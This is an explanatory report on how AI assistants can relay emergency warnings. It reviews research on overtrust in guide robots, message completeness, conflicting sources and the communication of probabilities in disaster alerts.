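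These results apply only loosely to assistants, because people who ask a chatbot a question know that an AI is answering and have chosen to ask it, so they probably trust it more than the average person in a survey does. The experiments do suggest that an assistant will persuade more people by saying "the sheriff has ordered Zone 4 to leave" than by giving the same advice on its own authority. No published experiment seems to show whether people forgive an AI's mistake in an alert less readily than an official's.

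### A guide robot in a staged fire

Some people's behavior when an alarm goes off is hard to reconcile with surveys in which people say they distrust AI. In the best-known study, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire and watched whether people followed a robot. Researchers call it *overtrust* when a person underestimates how likely a machine's recommendation is to be wrong, or how much harm following it could cause.

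Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, most of them students, who didn't know what the study was about. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led each of them to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. Then artificial smoke filled the hallway outside and set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building and away from the marked one they had come in by.

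All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. The researchers had expected that half to refuse. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said people seem to believe that such systems "know more about the world than they really do".

The result is striking but easy to overstate. Only 13 people had seen the robot fail. Even if one in ten such people would refuse to follow it, there would be a 25% chance that all 13 would follow it. Following the robot was also fairly reasonable, since there was smoke in the hallway they knew and the robot was indicating another way out. The experiment had no comparison group without a robot, so we can't tell how many people would have used the back exit anyway.

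Smaller follow-up tests come closer to showing overtrust. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave by the safe way they had come in, though some may have stood still and waited rather than obeyed it. Georgia Tech reports that some people followed the robot's directions towards a room blocked by furniture. Obvious errors during the emergency made people question the robot, but its earlier errors had not.

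Later studies have also found that people tend to follow a guide robot. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm on 112 unsuspecting participants, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant and less familiar exit. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a preregistered replication in virtual reality, in which exit choices, evacuation times and trust closely matched those in a physical building. These results don't settle whether people still follow a robot that has already failed.

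By contrast, Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, found that people lost significant trust in a robot after it failed once in a navigation task. *The Development of Overtrust* notes that people in the team's earlier virtual studies had not followed a faulty robot, and suggests that real danger may increase trust, perhaps because people hand responsibility to the robot. Wagner also cites another group's experiment in which a physical robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it.

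A better test would separate trust in the robot from obedience to the experimenter. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues have designed such a test, using a simulated shooting, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*. Before the shooting, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors, and participants are told they are free to leave the robot. In one condition, the robot then switches itself off, which will show what people do without its advice.

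It is hard to generalize from a robot in a corridor to an assistant on a phone. The robot was physically present, was labeled for the job, and seemed to belong to the people in charge of the building, whereas a user chooses to consult an assistant and can close the app. Still, the experiment gives designers a reason not to assume that one bad answer will make a user wary of the next.

An explanation may not protect users either. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), a robot explained its directions in a simulated emergency while a crowd went another way, and the explanations made people more likely to follow the robot. That is useful when the robot is right, but an assistant can also give a fluent explanation for wrong advice, and users under pressure may be unable to tell the difference. A link to the original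 order is a better safeguard because users can check it to catch the assistant's mistakes.

### Mountain rescues after chatbot planning

Recent rescues show people relying on assistants outside the laboratory, although they were planning trips, not responding to warnings. In 2026, three 20-year-olds called for help from Mount Shasta in California. They had brought too little food, reached the summit at 7.30 pm and lost their way coming down in the dark. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) reports that they blamed their poor planning partly on relying on Google's Gemini. The sheriff's office called their use of AI a "critical misstep", according to ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026). Nick Meyers, who manages the Forest Service's climbing centre there, thought they had "turned their brains off", but gave them credit for trying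 to prepare.

The case doesn't show that Gemini gave them bad advice. They also overestimated their fitness and kept climbing when they should have turned back, as people did long before chatbots existed. In another case, a helicopter crew rescued a 16-year-old from Crown Mountain in British Columbia. News stories focused on his use of Anthropic's Claude to plan the trip, but he later said he had also consulted Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails.

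A visitor to Mount Shasta believed an AI assistant over an official "No Camping" sign. She put up her tent near the sign and insisted that she was allowed to camp there, because AI had told her so.

If chatbots were causing many accidents, rescues should be rising. At Grand Teton National Park, the share of visitors who say they use AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year, but Meyers's office expects about a dozen rescues this year, which is average. Peterson also reports that search and rescue calls in Wyoming fell from 466 in 2025 to 312 so far in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers less than ten months. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 385 calls, below 2025 but slightly above the 377 in 2024. There is no sign of a surge, but the numbers are too small and too variable to rule out a modest effect.

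### When sources disagree

Su, Burgeno and Joslyn's *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions* suggests that an assistant's designers would be mistaken to hide disagreements between sources, even though warning researchers have long advised officials to be consistent. In the experiment, 349 students decided in each of 24 winter weeks whether to advise schools to close, based on two snow forecasts that sometimes disagreed. They lost two points for closing, and six for staying open on a day with six inches of snow or more.

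Students trusted a forecaster more after an accurate forecast than after an inaccurate one, with average ratings of 3.51 and 2.40 on a scale from 1 to 6. Disagreement between the forecasters did not significantly reduce trust overall. Students used both forecasts in their own estimates and made more cautious decisions when the forecasts differed. Similarly, in the Chinese experiments on government and AI warnings, people who received conflicting warnings tended to follow the higher-level one. They seem to have anticipated how much they would regret ignoring it.

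Conflicting advice can do more damage in a real emergency than in the study by Su and colleagues. Their students faced no danger, and the two forecasters were equals who usually differed by a couple of inches. A resident who hears both "leave" and "stay" can't average them the way one can average two forecasts in inches. Su and colleagues cite a survey after Hurricane Katrina which suggested that inconsistent evacuation orders had made African Americans more reluctant to leave.

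So an assistant should report a conflict and help resolve it. It can compare the times of the messages and say which body has authority over the decision. For example, it could say, "At 4.10 pm, the sheriff ordered Zone 4 to leave. A notice on the town's website says there's no need to evacuate, but it dates from 3.20, and the sheriff decides on evacuations here. Leave now." If the conflict remains, the assistant should recommend the action that does less harm if it turns out to be wrong. In the snow experiment, closing made sense once the chance of heavy snow exceeded one in three. Leaving home makes sense at a much lower chance of a fatal fire, because the harm from wrongly staying is so much greater.

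An assistant doesn't need to present every contradiction between sources as a dispute. For example, a viral video of a wave is no reason to doubt the tsunami centre's forecast. If a user asks about the video, the assistant can say that it doesn't match anything the centre has reported.

### Naming the source without slowing people down

An answer about a warning should therefore name the agency, say when it issued the message, and link to the original. An assistant can do this briefly for the resident of Zone 4: "At 4.10 pm, the sheriff ordered Zone 4, which includes your street, to leave. Take the south road. Here is the order." The link lets users who distrust AI rely on the sheriff instead, and makes it easy for those who trust AI too much to check the answer for mistakes. No study has measured these effects in conversations with an assistant.

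The software should copy the agency's name, the time and the link from the alert it retrieved. If the model generates these details itself, it may produce a convincing but false attribution, and people will be more likely to believe the error because they trust the agency.

A serious objection to linking to the evacuation order is that it sends people to another page when they should be leaving. Whether linking delays people overall depends on how many would have checked the order anyway. Suppose that finding the order without help takes four minutes, reading it through a link takes 30 seconds, and 90% of users follow the link when they get one.

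| Users who would check without a link | Average time without a link | Average time with a link |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 50% | 2 minutes | 27 seconds |
| 85% | 3 minutes 24 seconds | 27 seconds |

With these invented figures, the link saves time if more than about 11% of users would have checked without it. Most people seem to check warnings, as they did in the Boulder flood, although the alert there included an instruction to check.

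The objection is stronger if people keep reading after they have seen the order, and people in Boulder who followed a link tended to read for a long time. An assistant can reduce that risk by linking to the order itself rather than to a county homepage with other things to read. It should also put everything the user needs in the answer, in case the link doesn't load. When only minutes are left, it should tell the user to go now and let a passenger check the link on the way.

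## Describing the danger and saying what to do

Naming the sheriff as the source may convince someone that an evacuation order is real, but they still need to know what the danger is, whether it will reach them and what to do about it. Warning researchers have a standard list of what a warning should include to answer these questions.

### The five contents of a complete warning

The list goes back to Mileti and Sorensen's 1990 review. Researchers call a message *complete* if it has all five contents. The table shows what each one does for the recipient, according to *The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023). *Self-efficacy* is the belief that one can carry out an action, and *response efficacy* is the belief that the action will work.

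| Content | Question it answers | What it mainly improves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Who says so? | Understanding and belief | "County Fire Department" |
| Hazard and impact | What is happening, and what could it do to me? | Sense of risk, personalization | "A fast-moving wildfire could destroy homes and kill people who stay" |
| Location | Does this include me? | Understanding, personalization | "All homes between Mill Street and the river" |
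| Guidance | What should I do? | Understanding, self-efficacy | "Leave by the south road" |
| Time | When must I act? | Speed of response | "Leave now. The fire could arrive by 6 pm" |

A message can contain all five and still fail if one is vague. In Boulder, more than a quarter of the people who received a flood alert did not think it was meant for them, which Bean and colleagues attribute to phrases such as "in this area". In their experiments, a map showing both the danger area and the recipient's position helped people understand the warning and see that it applied to them, while a map without the recipient's position had the opposite effect. An assistant that knows the user's address can give the same information in words, such as "Your street is inside the evacuation zone."

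The only time an alert gives is often its expiration time, which Bean and colleagues consider confusing and possibly life-threatening. Someone who reads "until 8 pm" might think they have until then to leave. Vague names for a hazard also leave people guessing. Jeannette Sutton, a sociologist at the University at Albany who has led much of the recent research, discusses a wildfire alert that mentioned "hazardous materials" without saying what they were.

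### Most real alerts leave something out

*A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) examined 6,080 Wireless Emergency Alerts that authorities sent between 2012 and April 2022, and found that only 8.5% were complete. Olson's presentation of the study to FEMA, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, gives the share of alerts that included each type of content.

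| Content | 90-character alerts | 360-character alerts | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 81% | 92% | 84% |
| Name of the hazard | 70% | 81% | 74% |
| Guidance | 64% | 88% | 71% |
| Time | 33% | 54% | 39% |
| Source | 27% | 52% | 35% |
| All five | 3% | 21% | 8.5% |

The longer format, available since 2019, clearly helps. But almost four in five of the longer alerts were still incomplete, so lack of space can't be the only cause. The study left out National Weather Service alerts, so its figures cover only those sent by counties, cities and other authorities. People who ask an assistant about one of these alerts will often be missing the time or the source. An assistant with access to the original notice may be able to supply it.

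Even alerts that include guidance may put it in terms people don't understand. *Ember Alerts* (Kuligowski, Waugh and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,284 wildfire alerts and found inconsistent evacuation terms both within and between states. *Effective Alerts and Warnings* (Sutton, 2025), written testimony to Congress, describes one jurisdiction that uses levels 1, 2 and 3 while its neighbour uses "Ready", "Set" and "Go". Others distinguish voluntary from mandatory evacuation, or an "evacuation warning" from an "evacuation order". Sutton reports that many people in one of her team's studies couldn't tell which of the last two terms meant "prepare to leave" and which meant "leave now".

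People are understandably confused by the word "warning", because a Weather Service warning means they should act, while an evacuation warning means they should get ready. An assistant should therefore give the action along with the official term: "Your area is under an evacuation warning, which means you should get ready to leave. An evacuation order would mean you should leave now."

### The Warning Lexicon

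Officials often have to write alerts in a hurry, so Sutton, Olson and Waugh built a library of ready-made phrases for them. The Warning Lexicon covers 48 hazards, from blizzards to bomb threats, with 93 descriptions of their impacts and 112 protective actions. The researchers first broke down 470 message templates from eight US metropolitan areas. Fifteen hazard experts then checked the phrases or suggested changes, and five communication experts revised the language. They dropped "stay away from sick people", for instance, because it could stigmatise some groups and because people in public often can't tell who is sick.

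Few of the original templates described a hazard's impacts, so the researchers compiled most of those descriptions from the websites of government agencies and the American Red Cross. Of the 112 actions, 44 apply to only one hazard. An assistant that gives the same general safety tips in every emergency will therefore leave out much of what people need.

The Lexicon is only in English and has no maps or icons. It also leaves out nuclear attack, because those messages are complex and have to follow a particular sequence. Experts can confirm that the phrases are accurate, but finding out how the public reacts to them requires an experiment.

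### Do complete messages work better?

Messages built from the Lexicon did better than existing styles of alert on some measures in an experiment reported in *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025). According to *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025), each of 973 New Yorkers read one message about a blackout, an infectious disease, a police incident, heavy snow or a chemical release. The message was an incomplete alert in the usual style, a complete alert in the usual style, or a Lexicon alert.

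The Lexicon alerts produced the most understanding, belief and self-efficacy. The three types of alert did not differ in personalization, response efficacy or how able people felt to decide what to do. The type of alert also made no difference to whether people would look for more information about what had happened or what to do. These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests, and they don't support the claim that complete messages reduce milling.

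The experiment also can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the advice, because the messages differed in both. For the police incident, one version told people to stay inside and lock their doors, while another told them to avoid certain streets. In a second experiment, with 1,676 people in Detroit, Phoenix, San Diego, St. Louis and Tampa, the Lexicon again did better. But the team that built the Lexicon ran both experiments, and Sutton offers training and advice on alerts through her own company, so a test by other researchers would be valuable.

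*Content Mapping* (Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what each type of content contributes, by removing it from messages about a wildfire and a chemical release. The study compared a complete message with versions that lacked the source, the hazard and its impact, the location, the time or the guidance. It measured understanding, belief, personalization, ability to decide, both kinds of efficacy, information seeking and trust in the organisation. The effect of an omission depended on which content was missing and on the hazard.

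This complicates an earlier conclusion by Bean and colleagues, who found that guidance and the description of the hazard mattered most. The ranking may depend on the hazard, possibly because people who see a wildfire alert without guidance can guess that they should leave, whereas few people know what to do about a chemical cloud. An assistant that has to shorten its answer should therefore not always drop the same content.

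### Fear and something to do about it

People need to know both why they should act and what to do. The communication researcher Kim Witte's extended parallel process model explains why both matter in *fear appeals*, messages that try to frighten people into protecting themselves. According to the model, people who feel threatened will try to control the danger if they believe they can do something effective. If they feel helpless, they will try to control their fear instead, for example by telling themselves that the danger is exaggerated.

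If an assistant tells a man without a car that the wildfire below his hillside home could kill him and that he must drive out immediately, he may believe that driving would save him (response efficacy) but know that he can't do it (low self-efficacy). The assistant might help him by giving him the phone number for evacuation transport or suggesting that he ask a neighbour for a lift, but not by describing the fire more vividly.

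Research on fear appeals only partly supports this picture for emergency warnings. *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages* (Sutton, Vos and colleagues, 2018) cites Witte's work and a 2013 meta-analysis by Peters and colleagues for the view that fear can motivate people, especially when they think they know how to protect themselves. The paper adds that nobody had yet studied how fear works in warning messages.

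In their own experiment, which was a first step, they asked 401 adults, nearly all Californians, to imagine receiving a tsunami warning on holiday. One group read a 140-character message, and another read a long message that named the towns at risk, explained what the waves could do and gave specific instructions.

| Average rating | 140-character message | Long, specific message |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding (1 to 6) | 4.27 | 4.95 |
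| Help in deciding what to do (1 to 6) | 4.41 | 5.06 |
| Fear (1 to 7) | 4.41 | 5.13 |

The long message frightened people more but also left them better able to decide, so designers needn't treat some fear as a sign of a bad answer. The experiment can't show whether the fear itself helped, because the long message added both threat and guidance and the researchers did not measure efficacy. Unlike the longer radiation message in the milling experiments, this message did not significantly change people's willingness to act before checking elsewhere.

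Vague warnings can frighten people too. In earlier focus groups, some people became very anxious because they couldn't tell from a tsunami message whether they or their families were at risk. Greater fear doesn't necessarily make people act faster. In the Boulder flood, Bean and colleagues found no relationship between how afraid people felt and how long they took to start avoiding flooded areas.

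Better evidence shows that beliefs about the action matter, though it comes from studies of how people prepare for future disasters. Lindell and Perry report that people are more likely to take a precaution if they think it protects people and property well. Cost and effort had only small effects, which could have been due to chance, perhaps because the precautions in those studies were cheap. Leaving home at night with small children is much harder, so effort may matter more in an emergency.

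Agencies often describe a threat without telling people what to do about it. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that only about one in seven of 1,287 tweets about wildfire smoke told people to do anything, such as stay indoors or wear a respirator. An assistant should state the danger accurately, without exaggerating it, and then immediately give an action that this particular user can take.

### "Boil your water"

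Guidance can recommend the right action but leave people unsure how to follow it. Lindell and Perry point out that a boil-water notice may leave people wondering whether they need boiled water for making coffee, cooking pasta, showering, or washing dishes, hands, kitchen counters and clothes. These notices also often omit alternatives such as bottled water.

People may get little guidance from emergency warnings. During Boston's water contamination in May 2010, the warnings that reached residents mentioned an average of only 2.3 of five recommended elements, according to *Residents' Responses to the May 1-4 2010 Boston Water Contamination Incident* (Prater and Huang, 2014).

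An assistant is well suited to these follow-up questions, but it can't answer them by common sense alone. A coffee maker, for example, heats water but may not keep it boiling long enough to kill germs. Boiling also doesn't remove chemicals, so the answer depends on what has contaminated the water. The assistant should look for the utility's or health department's instructions before saying something is safe.

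Some common instructions are unclear. People in Boulder who heard siren warnings to move to "higher ground" had very different ideas of how high to go. In a focus group, some readers thought "Denver PD Shelter now" meant they should look for a shelter run by the Denver police. "Go inside, close the doors and windows, and stay there" is longer but less likely to be misunderstood.

### "I smell smoke and see a glow, what should I do?"

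A typical long answer to this question opens with sympathy and lists possible causes of the smoke and glow, such as a wildfire, a burning building or a controlled burn. It suggests checking the local news, closing the windows, running an air purifier, packing documents and medicines, and being ready to leave if conditions get worse. It ends with advice to call emergency services if in immediate danger. None of this is false, but someone who should already be leaving has to read to the end and then judge for themselves whether conditions have got worse.

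Suppose it is 9.45 pm, the user lives on Hill Street, and the assistant can look up official notices. The assistant can then replace each general statement with a specific one.

| Content | Typical long answer | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | "Be prepared to leave if conditions worsen." | "Leave now by the south road. Don't stop to pack." |
| Source | "Follow the advice of local authorities." | "The sheriff ordered the evacuation." |
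| Location | "Dry, hilly areas are at higher risk." | "Zone 4 includes Hill Street." |
| Hazard and impact | "There are several possible causes." | "A wildfire is moving towards you." |
| Time | "Conditions can change rapidly." | "It could reach your street by 10.15." |

The whole answer might read: "Leave now by the south road. At 9.40 pm the sheriff ordered Zone 4, which includes Hill Street, to evacuate. A wildfire is moving towards you and could reach your street by 10.15. Don't stop to pack. If you can't leave without help, call 911 now. Here is the order."

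These 50 words take about 12 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, compared with 75 seconds for a 300-word answer. They would also fit in a 360-character alert. The assistant should include the arrival time only if officials have given one, and the route only if it knows the road is open. A model wildfire alert from PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, likewise includes a road to take, a road the fire has blocked, and an instruction not to delay to pack. Packing is sensible when a household has time to spare, but here the drive could take most of the remaining half hour.

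An assistant without live data can't tell whether the fire is in the user's kitchen or on a distant hill, but it can still put the urgent actions first: "If the fire or smoke is inside your building, get everyone out now and call 911 from outside. If it's outdoors and you can see flames, or the glow is getting closer, leave now and head away from it. Otherwise, get your keys, medicines and pets together so you can leave quickly. I can't see live alerts, so check your county's emergency page for evacuation orders."

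Research on official messages does not support putting the action first. US guidance for 360-character alerts recommends starting with the source and the hazard. Bean and colleagues found that 90-character messages did slightly better when they gave the source and then the guidance, but the difference could have been due to chance. In 1,380-character messages, early guidance confused many readers, who were told where to go long before they learned why.

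An assistant's user has already noticed the smoke and asked what to do, so "Leave now" answers their question, even though it might confuse someone who receives it as an unexpected phone alert. This is an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it. Giving the source and the reason in the same sentence as the action, as the rewritten answer does, should avoid most of the confusion.

The details can follow in a second message. In the tsunami experiment, people understood the long warning about equally well when it arrived as a series of 11 short messages. An assistant could likewise first tell the user to leave, then add information about shelters while the user is getting into the car, if someone else is driving.

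### Which questions to ask, and when

A conditional instruction can sometimes save a turn by replacing a clarifying question. "If you can't leave without help, call 911 now" takes about two seconds to read, while an exchange to find out whether the user needs help might take two minutes. The Lexicon also uses conditional instructions, such as what to do "IF DRIVING".

This works when there are only a few possible answers and the advice for each is short. It doesn't work for location, because an assistant can't list the advice for every street.

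| What the assistant needs to know | Why it matters | When to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Decides whether an order applies and which road is safe | Ask first, if the assistant can use the answer to look up alerts |
| Mobility | Someone who needs help must call for it early | Include a conditional instruction in the first answer |
| Transport | A person without a car needs a lift, a bus or a route on foot | Include it in the first answer if there is room, otherwise ask next |
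| Animals | Pets need carriers and a place that accepts them, and horses may need a trailer | Ask early if there are hours to spare, but not if there are only minutes |

The obstacles to evacuation described earlier support most of these choices. Lindell and Perry also note that people often need information about arrangements for pets and for relatives with major medical needs. No study seems to have tested the order in which an assistant should ask about them.

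Other questions can wait until people have started to leave. Lindell and Perry describe a detailed evacuation plan as one that includes how to reunite the family, whether the destination is available, and what to do if the main route or vehicle isn't. A passenger can work through these with an assistant on the way.

### When the right action reverses

An assistant that answers "leave now" by default will sometimes send people into danger, because a small change in the situation can make staying the correct advice.

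| Situation | Right action | What changes | Right action then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wildfire is approaching | Leave | The danger is a toxic cloud outside, and officials order people to shelter | Stay inside and close the doors and windows |
| A tsunami is hours away | Go to high ground | There is no time to reach high ground | Climb to an upper floor of a strong building |
| A blizzard has stranded a car | Stay in the car | The danger is floodwater rising around the car | Get on the roof, or leave the car for higher ground |

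In *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, Snair, Miller and Erwin use a simulated alert about an ammonia leak from a derailed train as an example of bad writing. The alert tells everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols" and not to evacuate. Many readers won't know that "SIP" stands for "shelter in place". If one of them asks an assistant what to do, and the assistant reacts only to the words "train derailment", it might tell them to drive away, perhaps straight into the ammonia. A good answer would begin: "Stay inside. Close all doors and windows and turn off any fan or air conditioner that brings in outside air."

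Smoke and a glow could also come from a burning chemical plant. People then usually have to either leave or shelter, and the right choice depends on the chemical, the wind and how soon they could get away. Officials may not say at first which to do. Sutton writes in *A complete message for a chemical fire* that after the train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, details came out slowly and without clear information on how people should protect themselves. Until officials give instructions, the assistant should say that it doesn't know whether the user should leave or shelter, and tell them to ask the emergency services. Meanwhile, the user should keep out of the smoke, which is the purpose of both actions. FEMA similarly advises officials to say plainly what they know and don't know about a chemical release, and whether an instruction is only a precaution.

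The same tsunami can call for opposite advice depending on how much time people have before it arrives. Suppose an earthquake has just shaken a coastal town and the first wave could arrive in 15 minutes. High ground is two kilometres away, about 26 minutes on foot. A concrete hotel is five minutes away, and climbing to its fourth floor takes another three.

time to spare if walking to high ground = 15 − 26 = −11 minutes

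time to spare if climbing the hotel = 15 − 5 − 3 = 7 minutes

The hotel is the better choice with 15 minutes left, but high ground is better with an hour, because nobody can be sure how high the water will rise or whether the building will withstand it. Before recommending a long walk inland, an assistant should therefore find out how much time is left. If it doesn't know, it can say: "Go to high ground now. If you can't get there within minutes, climb as high as you can in a strong concrete building."

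### What language models have learned about writing warnings

A model may describe an unfamiliar hazard well and still give poor advice about it. Evidence for this comes from *CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026), which presents about 100,000 warning messages covering 13 kinds of crisis, along with 300,000 deliberately flawed versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote them using descriptions from FEMA's archive of alerts and a database of terrorist attacks, following expert guidelines on wording and FEMA's instructions on what people should do.

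Two experts in crisis communication checked 1,000 of the good messages. They found wrong advice in five and made minor edits to another 38. The rate of wrong advice was low, but if that rate held for the whole collection, about 500 good messages would contain wrong advice.

Gonella and colleagues then used the messages to train a small model from Meta's Llama 3 family. In one experiment, they trained it on two of three kinds of crisis (attacks, tornadoes and winter weather) and tested it on the third. They trained one version with FEMA's instructions in its prompts and another without. The two versions described the new threat about equally well, but the version with the instructions gave better advice. Another language model, used as a judge, rated that version's messages better in 74% of cases for attacks, 71% for winter weather and 63% for tornadoes. The gap may have been smallest for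 tornadoes because the original model was already best at giving tornado advice.

The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and a judge's preference doesn't prove that the advice is correct. Gonella and colleagues did little analysis of factual accuracy and say that such systems should assist experts, not replace them. Still, the result is a good reason to give an assistant the official instructions for the hazard, even if it already writes convincing alerts. All the messages were for the general public, so the experiments don't show whether a model would change its advice for someone who can't walk or has no car.

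## Conveying uncertainty

An AI assistant advising people during a wildfire has to tell them what is uncertain without giving them a reason to stay. Telling them to leave is easy when the sheriff has ordered an evacuation and flames are two streets away. More often, nobody knows where the fire will go, the latest notice is an hour old, and the assistant may have misread it.

### Three doubts behind one hedge

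Suppose someone near a rising river asks whether to move, and the assistant replies, "There may be some risk of flooding, but I can't be certain." The person can't tell whether the assistant is unsure about the river, the age of its information or its reasoning, and each calls for a different response.

| What is uncertain | A sentence that says so | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether and where the hazard will strike | "Forecasters give a 30% chance that the river will reach Mill Street tonight." | Take the precautions that are worthwhile at 30% |
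| Whether the information is current | "The latest notice I can see is from 4.10 pm, and it's now 5.30." | Look for a newer notice |
| Whether the model's reasoning is right | "I think Mill Street is in Zone 4, but I may have misread the map." | Check the map |

A user who mistakes doubt about the river for doubt about the assistant may enter the ambiguity cycle, checking one source after another even though none can settle the question. Mistaking doubt about the assistant for doubt about the river is worse. If the assistant never checked the alerts, its "may" reflects its own lack of information, but the user may conclude that forecasters think a flood is only possible, even though they have already issued a warning. The software should add the time of the latest notice automatically, because Fadurudeen's instruction to disclose missing alerts mostly failed.

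### Should a warning sound certain?

Mileti and Sorensen advise officials to word warnings with certainty, even when they are unsure what the hazard will do. That seems sensible if people use any doubt as an excuse to wait. But if forecasters think a fire has a one in five chance of reaching a street, an assistant that says it *will* reach the street misleads its user and will usually be wrong.

The two aims conflict only if admitting uncertainty leads people to make worse decisions or trust the source less. Most experiments on this question use weather forecasts.

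### Salting roads with and without probabilities

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) used an earlier version of the road-salting game from the false-alarm experiment. In LeClerc's account, students decided on each of 120 winter nights whether to pay $1,000 for salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the roads froze. Everyone saw a forecast temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100, and others got advice on whether to salt. The forecast error averaged 3.3°F on half of the nights and 6.5°F on the other half.

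The table shows the results for the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The dollar figures are how much worse their decisions were, on average, than the best possible ones.

| What students saw besides the temperature | Shortfall per night, accurate forecasts | Shortfall per night, inaccurate forecasts | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
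| Chance as a percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Chance as a frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Students who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more. Their decisions also suffered less when the forecasts became less accurate. A freeze is more likely after a forecast of 34°F when forecasts are less accurate, so these students were right to salt more often. Students who didn't see the probabilities salted less often, perhaps because they had stopped taking the forecasts seriously.

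The other 134 students saw the inaccurate forecasts first, and for them the probabilities made no significant difference to decisions or trust. Their average trust rose from 2.02 to 2.36 when the forecasts improved, but stayed below the 2.86 of students who had started with accurate ones. LeClerc's conclusion that trust, once lost, could not be regained is therefore slightly too strong. Stating probabilities may protect trust, but the experiment provides no evidence that doing so restores lost trust.

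Probabilities also made advice more effective. In the false-alarm experiment, when the computer aid advised salting at a 20% chance of freezing, including the probability of freezing in the advice cut the expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night, and students followed the advice more. In a separate experiment, explaining the mathematics behind the advice or its long-run benefit improved neither trust nor the average cost of students' decisions. Students seem to have needed the probability for that night more than an explanation of the method.

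### When a low number makes people take less care

Disasters that call for evacuation are rarer and more harmful than freezing on an ordinary winter night. LeClerc tested a rare event by adding one night on which the temperature might fall to 0°F. Protecting the roads at that temperature required a special treatment that cost $2,000. The penalty for not using it if the temperature fell that low was $12,000, so the treatment was worth buying when the chance of 0°F was about 17% or more. The table shows the share of students who bought it.

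| Chance of 0°F or below | Saw only the temperature | Also saw the percentage | Also saw a comparison with a typical night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

At a 24% chance, students who saw the percentage were far less likely to protect the roads than those who saw only a forecast of 3°F. Nearly all students acted when told that the odds of such cold were 9.5 times greater than on a typical winter night. But this comparison also led 41% to pay for road treatment at a 10% chance, when it wasn't worth the money. Each result comes from only about two dozen students making one decision, but the gaps are large.

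An assistant that only says "there's a 24% chance the fire will reach you" could therefore do harm. It should also say what to do, and perhaps how unusual the danger is. The experiment did not test adding advice or a comparison to the percentage on the rare night.

A much larger body of research supports giving probabilities in general. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 327 studies for US forecasters. Nearly all the studies that compared forecasts with and without probabilities found that probabilities improved decisions, trust or understanding. However, the review lists unlikely events with severe consequences, the kind that matter most here, among the top priorities for further research.

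The benefit of conveying uncertainty comes from specific probabilities, so an assistant gains nothing by reminding users that nobody can predict the future. Ripberger and colleagues warn that a blanket statement such as "it is impossible to ever know for sure what will happen" can undermine trust.

### What people understand by "likely"

People interpret words such as "likely" and "possible" differently, and their interpretations also depend on the event. According to Ripberger and colleagues, someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% will probably take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%. There is less evidence for this effect of severity than for most of their findings. People also often take "improbable" to mean a chance of about 1% when the speaker meant 10–20%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accordingly treats a language model's hedge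 as a spread of probabilities that readers might perceive, not as one number.

Two phrases can give the same odds but leave different impressions. "The fire will probably miss you" draws attention to safety, while "there's a small chance the fire will reach you" draws attention to the fire. Descriptions of timing can also mislead. People told that something may happen within a certain period tend to think it more likely near the end, so a user who hears "within the next six hours" may assume they have several hours to spare. It is safer to say "it could happen at any time between now and 6 pm."

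Ripberger and colleagues recommend putting a number next to a word like "possible", as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% to 30% chance) this evening", and saying what the number refers to. A 2% chance of a tornado could refer to a whole city or one street. Their example includes the explanation that a tornado comes within 25 miles of the reader on one in every 50 days with similar conditions.

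Numerical probabilities help only if someone has calculated them. If the Weather Service says "likely" and the assistant changes it to "70%", the assistant has invented the precision. It should repeat the agency's word and give a range only if the agency has published one.

### How people read a model's doubts

The clearest recent evidence on hedging by language models comes from *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). The researchers used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person told an AI which piece to place but couldn't see which one it chose. They asked 210 people to read the AI's messages and judge whether it had picked the right piece.

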